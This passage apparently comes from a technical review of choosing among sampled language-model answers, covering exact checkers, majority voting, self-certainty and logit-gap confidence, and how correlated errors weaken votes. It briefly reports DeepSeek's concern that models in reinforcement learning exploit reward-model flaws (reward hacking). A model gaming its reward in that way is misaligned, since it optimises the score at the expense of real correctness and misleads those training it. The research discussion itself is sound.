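Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on pairs, mostly with preference labels, and did not test best-of-N. In a knockout between 64 samples, the rule could settle the easy comparisons with one token each. But if the model's first verdict confidently favours a polished wrong answer, the model never writes the comparison that might have exposed the error. A user can estimate this risk by measuring how often first verdicts above the threshold are wrong on labelled samples.

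Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, extend the idea to several kinds of check with different costs. An answer passes only if its average score on every check is reliably above a set threshold. Their method tries to approve as many answers as the budget allows and returns no verdict on the rest. The estimated cost of approving an answer is

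Σ 2c / (μ − ξ)²,

where c is the cost of running one kind of check once, μ is the answer's true average score on it, and ξ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, an answer that averages 0.75 costs 16 times as much to approve as one that averages 0.9. The method therefore spends its budget on the answers that look cheapest to approve, and the researchers report that it approved more good answers than competing methods.

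The guarantee covers random variation between runs of a check, not mistakes that the verifier repeats.

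## Choosing without a reward model: exact checks, votes and the generator's confidence

Many tasks do not need a learned score. If a program can check an answer, the user should run that program first. Otherwise, if the final answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote needs nothing beyond the samples. The generator's token probabilities also take almost no extra compute and are available for any text, but they predict correctness less well than one might hope.

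### Exact checkers in training and in use

DeepSeek relied on exact checks to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%.

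DeepSeek used no neural reward model, outcome or process, for reasoning tasks. It says that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws (reward hacking), and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, where no rule could decide which answer was better. But it added the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

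Both reasons concern training, and best-of-N carries less risk of reward hacking because the generator does not learn from the scores. DeepSeek's choice is therefore weak evidence against using a reward model to pick answers.

A new question has no answer key, so any check used to choose among samples has to work without one. Unit tests and proof checkers can do this, as can programs that check simple constraints, such as whether a proposed root satisfies an equation or whether a timetable has no clashes.

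Tests can miss errors. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 8, 5] and [2, 2]. A program that starts its maximum at 0 and updates it whenever it reads a larger number will pass both tests, but it returns 0 instead of −1 for [−4, −1].

Wrong programs that pass the tests do more harm when correct programs are rare. Suppose correct programs always pass and each wrong one has a 5% chance of passing. If 10% of the samples are correct, so are 69% of those that pass. If only 1% are correct, that share drops to 17%, and drawing more samples does not raise it. With 64 samples in the 1% case, at least one program passes 98% of the time, but a random pick from those that pass is wrong five times out of six. Better tests help far more, since a second set that caught 95% of the remaining wrong programs would raise the share from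 17% to 80%.

The user can also run the passing programs on new inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and pick one from the largest group. This is a majority vote on what the programs do, and it works when the wrong programs fail in different ways.

### Why agreement is evidence

A correct answer can win a vote with fewer than half the samples. If the generator reaches it 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, 40 samples give the correct answer about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4. If 45% of the samples instead reach the same wrong answer, that answer gets about 18 votes and will usually win.

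Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the probability the generator gave the whole answer, adjusted for length, did no better, at 74.1%, because the generator gave nearly all its answers similar probabilities.

Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. In the arithmetic tests, a program took the first number after the words "The answer is". A rule that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different splits the vote. Names and short phrases are harder to match, but a language model can group them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using a reward model in a similar way, to decide whether a free-text answer matched the expected one.

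Some longer answers can be compared if the prompt asks for a short conclusion, such as the name of one diagnosis at the end of a medical answer. The vote then supports only the diagnosis, not the advice around it.

### When wrong answers coincide

On hard questions, one wrong answer is often more common than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because voting may lower the chance of a correct answer from 20% to almost zero on one question but raise it from 50% to almost 100% on another. Voting is therefore still useful for raising average accuracy, but agreement does not prove that an answer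 is correct. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found high agreement informative but far from reliable.

Polling several different models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because the vote weighted the weaker models the same as the best one.

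*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra voters. If γ is the correlation between two voters' results, n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.5, fifteen models are worth about two. Even with γ = 0.1, a thousand are worth only about ten.

Because a vote takes so little compute, any other method has to beat it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends separately counting rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and regressions, where it does the opposite. In the earlier example with 500 questions, best-of-32 had 30 rescues and 20 regressions. A method with 12 rescues and 2 regressions would have the same net gain of ten questions but would give much stronger evidence of a real improvement.

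### Self-certainty

A generator that puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens is confident about what comes next. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, turn this into a score for the whole answer:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. The formula measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. The table shows its value at one position with a vocabulary of four tokens.

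| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.32 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

For the second row, multiplying each probability by 4 gives 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The logarithms are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92. Their average is −0.43, and changing the sign gives a score of 0.43. A two-token answer whose positions matched the second and fourth rows would score 1.25, the average of the two rows' scores.

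The second and third rows have the same most likely token with the same probability, but the third row scores three times as high because the generator gives two of its other tokens almost no probability. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so most of the score comes from tokens the generator would almost never write.

Kang and colleagues used the score both for ordinary best-of-N and for a vote in which the answer ranked r out of N by self-certainty gets (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes. With p = 0 this is a majority vote, and with a very large p only the top-ranked answer counts. Suppose the top two of five samples are correct and the other three share a wrong answer. With p = 1 the correct answer wins by 5 + 4 = 9 votes to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while a majority vote would return the wrong one.

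The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, with 32 samples on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other tests. On CRUXEval, the model must give the output of short programs. The weighted vote uses p = 1.2.

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
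| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 26.7 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

Self-certainty on its own beat a single answer but lost to voting on every test. As a weight, it added at most 0.7 points, and the best p varied with the number of samples.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, claims that self-certainty scales like a reward model but includes no reward model for direct comparison. The results of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, allow a rough comparison because they also chose among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Their 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gained 6.2 points over one answer on MATH and 8.8 on GSM8K, while self-certainty gained 7.6 and 6.8. The prompts and questions differed, so this shows only that the gains were similar in size. In Kang and colleagues' test on MATH, majority voting gained about 14 points.

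### What the generator's confidence tracks

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five newer reasoning models on AIME problems and GPQA. With 256 answers per question, average accuracy was 78.7% for majority vote, 73.9% for choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty, and 79.6% for a vote weighted by self-certainty.

The researchers traced the weak result to confidence being a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question is right. Self-certainty ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question 61.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It was better at separating questions the generator usually got right from those it usually got wrong, at 73.3%. Pooling answers to different questions can hide this weakness. A similar measure, the logit gap, scored 80% on pooled answers, where about 99%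 of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions, but only 58% on pairs of answers to the same question.

The logit gap is the difference between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap near the end of an answer best predicted correctness, so they weighted votes by the average gap over the last 500 tokens. The first column of figures in the table shows how often the gap, averaged over the whole answer, ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

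| Generator | Ranked correctly (%) | Majority vote (%) | Weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66 | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

Weighting votes by confidence helped the three generators whose confidence ranked answers best and did almost nothing for the other two. A user can therefore test how well a generator's confidence ranks answers on a few hundred labelled questions before deciding whether to use weights.

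Zhou and colleagues also used confidence in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to draw. Combined with the weighted vote, this reached 79.5% with 82% fewer tokens than a vote over 256 answers. But a plain vote over 32 answers reached 78.3% with 87.5% fewer tokens than the 256-answer vote, so most of the reduction in tokens comes from drawing fewer answers.

Confidence may reflect fluent wording more than sound reasoning. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) shuffled the steps of solutions before computing confidence, and in another test hid the earlier steps while the model scored each later one. The accuracy of the chosen answers usually changed little, although it fell clearly for some combinations of model and test. If confidence depended on the logic of the solution, accuracy should have fallen much more. Zhou and colleagues also found that generators are more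 confident about digits, symbols and punctuation than about words, so a solution with more formulas tends to score higher regardless of whether it is correct.

### Reasoning makes errors coincide more often

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects the assumption behind voting. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long written chain of reasoning, using the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning from differences in training. The study covers two Qwen3 models in both modes and four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in all.

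The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a problem has n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the chance is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the original six-sample example, the wrong answers were 24, 24 and 20. One of the three possible pairs matches, so C is 1/3. The table gives the average C for the Qwen3 models.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
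|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Several of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why they all point the same way. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so the two modes failed on different problems. When Althoubi kept only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

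A preference for certain positions in a list of options cannot explain the difference, since both modes use the same weights and are given the same options. Such preferences can still inflate agreement. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which reordering the options lowered the accuracy of a majority vote from 50% to 29%. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy precaution, because it spreads the votes that come from position alone across different answers.

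Voting remained at least as useful overall with reasoning. Wrong answers agreed with each other more, but this could change the result only on problems where fewer than half the samples were right, and the share of such problems fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100% for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

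Althoubi then tried seven ways of weighting the votes, using signals such as token entropy, answer probability and length, alone or combined. Across eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model) and five tests, none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Weighing the two sets of results

Althoubi's result and the gains from self-certainty conflict less than they seem to. The 280 combinations did not include self-certainty and used eight samples per problem instead of 64 or 256. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points on average, too little to detect in a test of a few hundred problems.

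Kang and colleagues found an average gain over voting of about 0.4 points with an older model that does not reason at length, and Zhou and colleagues found one of about 0.9 points with reasoning models and 256 samples. Together, the studies suggest a small benefit that varies with the generator and probably grows with the number of samples. None of them supports replacing the vote with the single most confident answer when final answers can be compared.

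Short factual questions may be an exception, but the margins are small. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a trained probe to estimate Qwen3-14B's confidence from its hidden states and pick one of 32 answers. The chosen answer was right on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 77.1% for voting. On NQ-open, it was right on 45.8%, compared with 49.2% for voting.

Whether a signal counts for or against an answer can also depend on the generator's settings. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's own tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A plausible explanation is that after a long chain of reasoning, the model assigns high probability to whatever conclusion it has reached, right or wrong. A weighting rule that works with one generator therefore needs to be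 tested again with the next.

Votes and confidence are even riskier as training rewards. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that accuracy rises and then falls, because such training reinforces whatever answers the generator was already most likely to give.

### Open-ended text and the choice of method

Essays, explanations and advice usually have no exact check, and no two samples match, so votes can't choose between them. Self-certainty can still score each one. On LiveCodeBench, where each sample is a different program, Kang and colleagues found that picking by self-certainty beat a single deterministic answer with both generators they tried. With the Llama model, the accuracy of those picks stayed far below coverage.

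Another score that needs no labels is the probability that a second language model gives to the generator's text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) used it as a reward to train small generators. Language models acting as judges preferred the trained generators to the original ones in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. In one test, training with a second model that had random weights still reached 55.8%, so not all of the gain came from what the second model had learned. The paper did not use the score to choose among answers, where it has the obvious weakness that a common misconception can also get a high probability.

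For open-ended text, then, the only option designed to assess the content is a learned score from a reward model or a reasoning verifier. The table shows where to start with each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Try first | What it needs | When to add a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer, such as code with tests or a formal proof | Exact checker | Tests or rules that catch the likely errors, without an answer key | When several answers pass incomplete tests |
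| Short comparable answer, such as a number, an option or a name | Majority vote, then a vote weighted by confidence | A rule for matching answers; token probabilities and some labelled questions for the weights | When the right answer is often present but rarely the most common |
| Open-ended text, such as advice or an essay | Reward model or reasoning verifier | Preference or correctness labels, or a language model able to judge the subject, and a test against human judgement | From the start, because checks and votes do not apply and confidence mostly tracks fluency |
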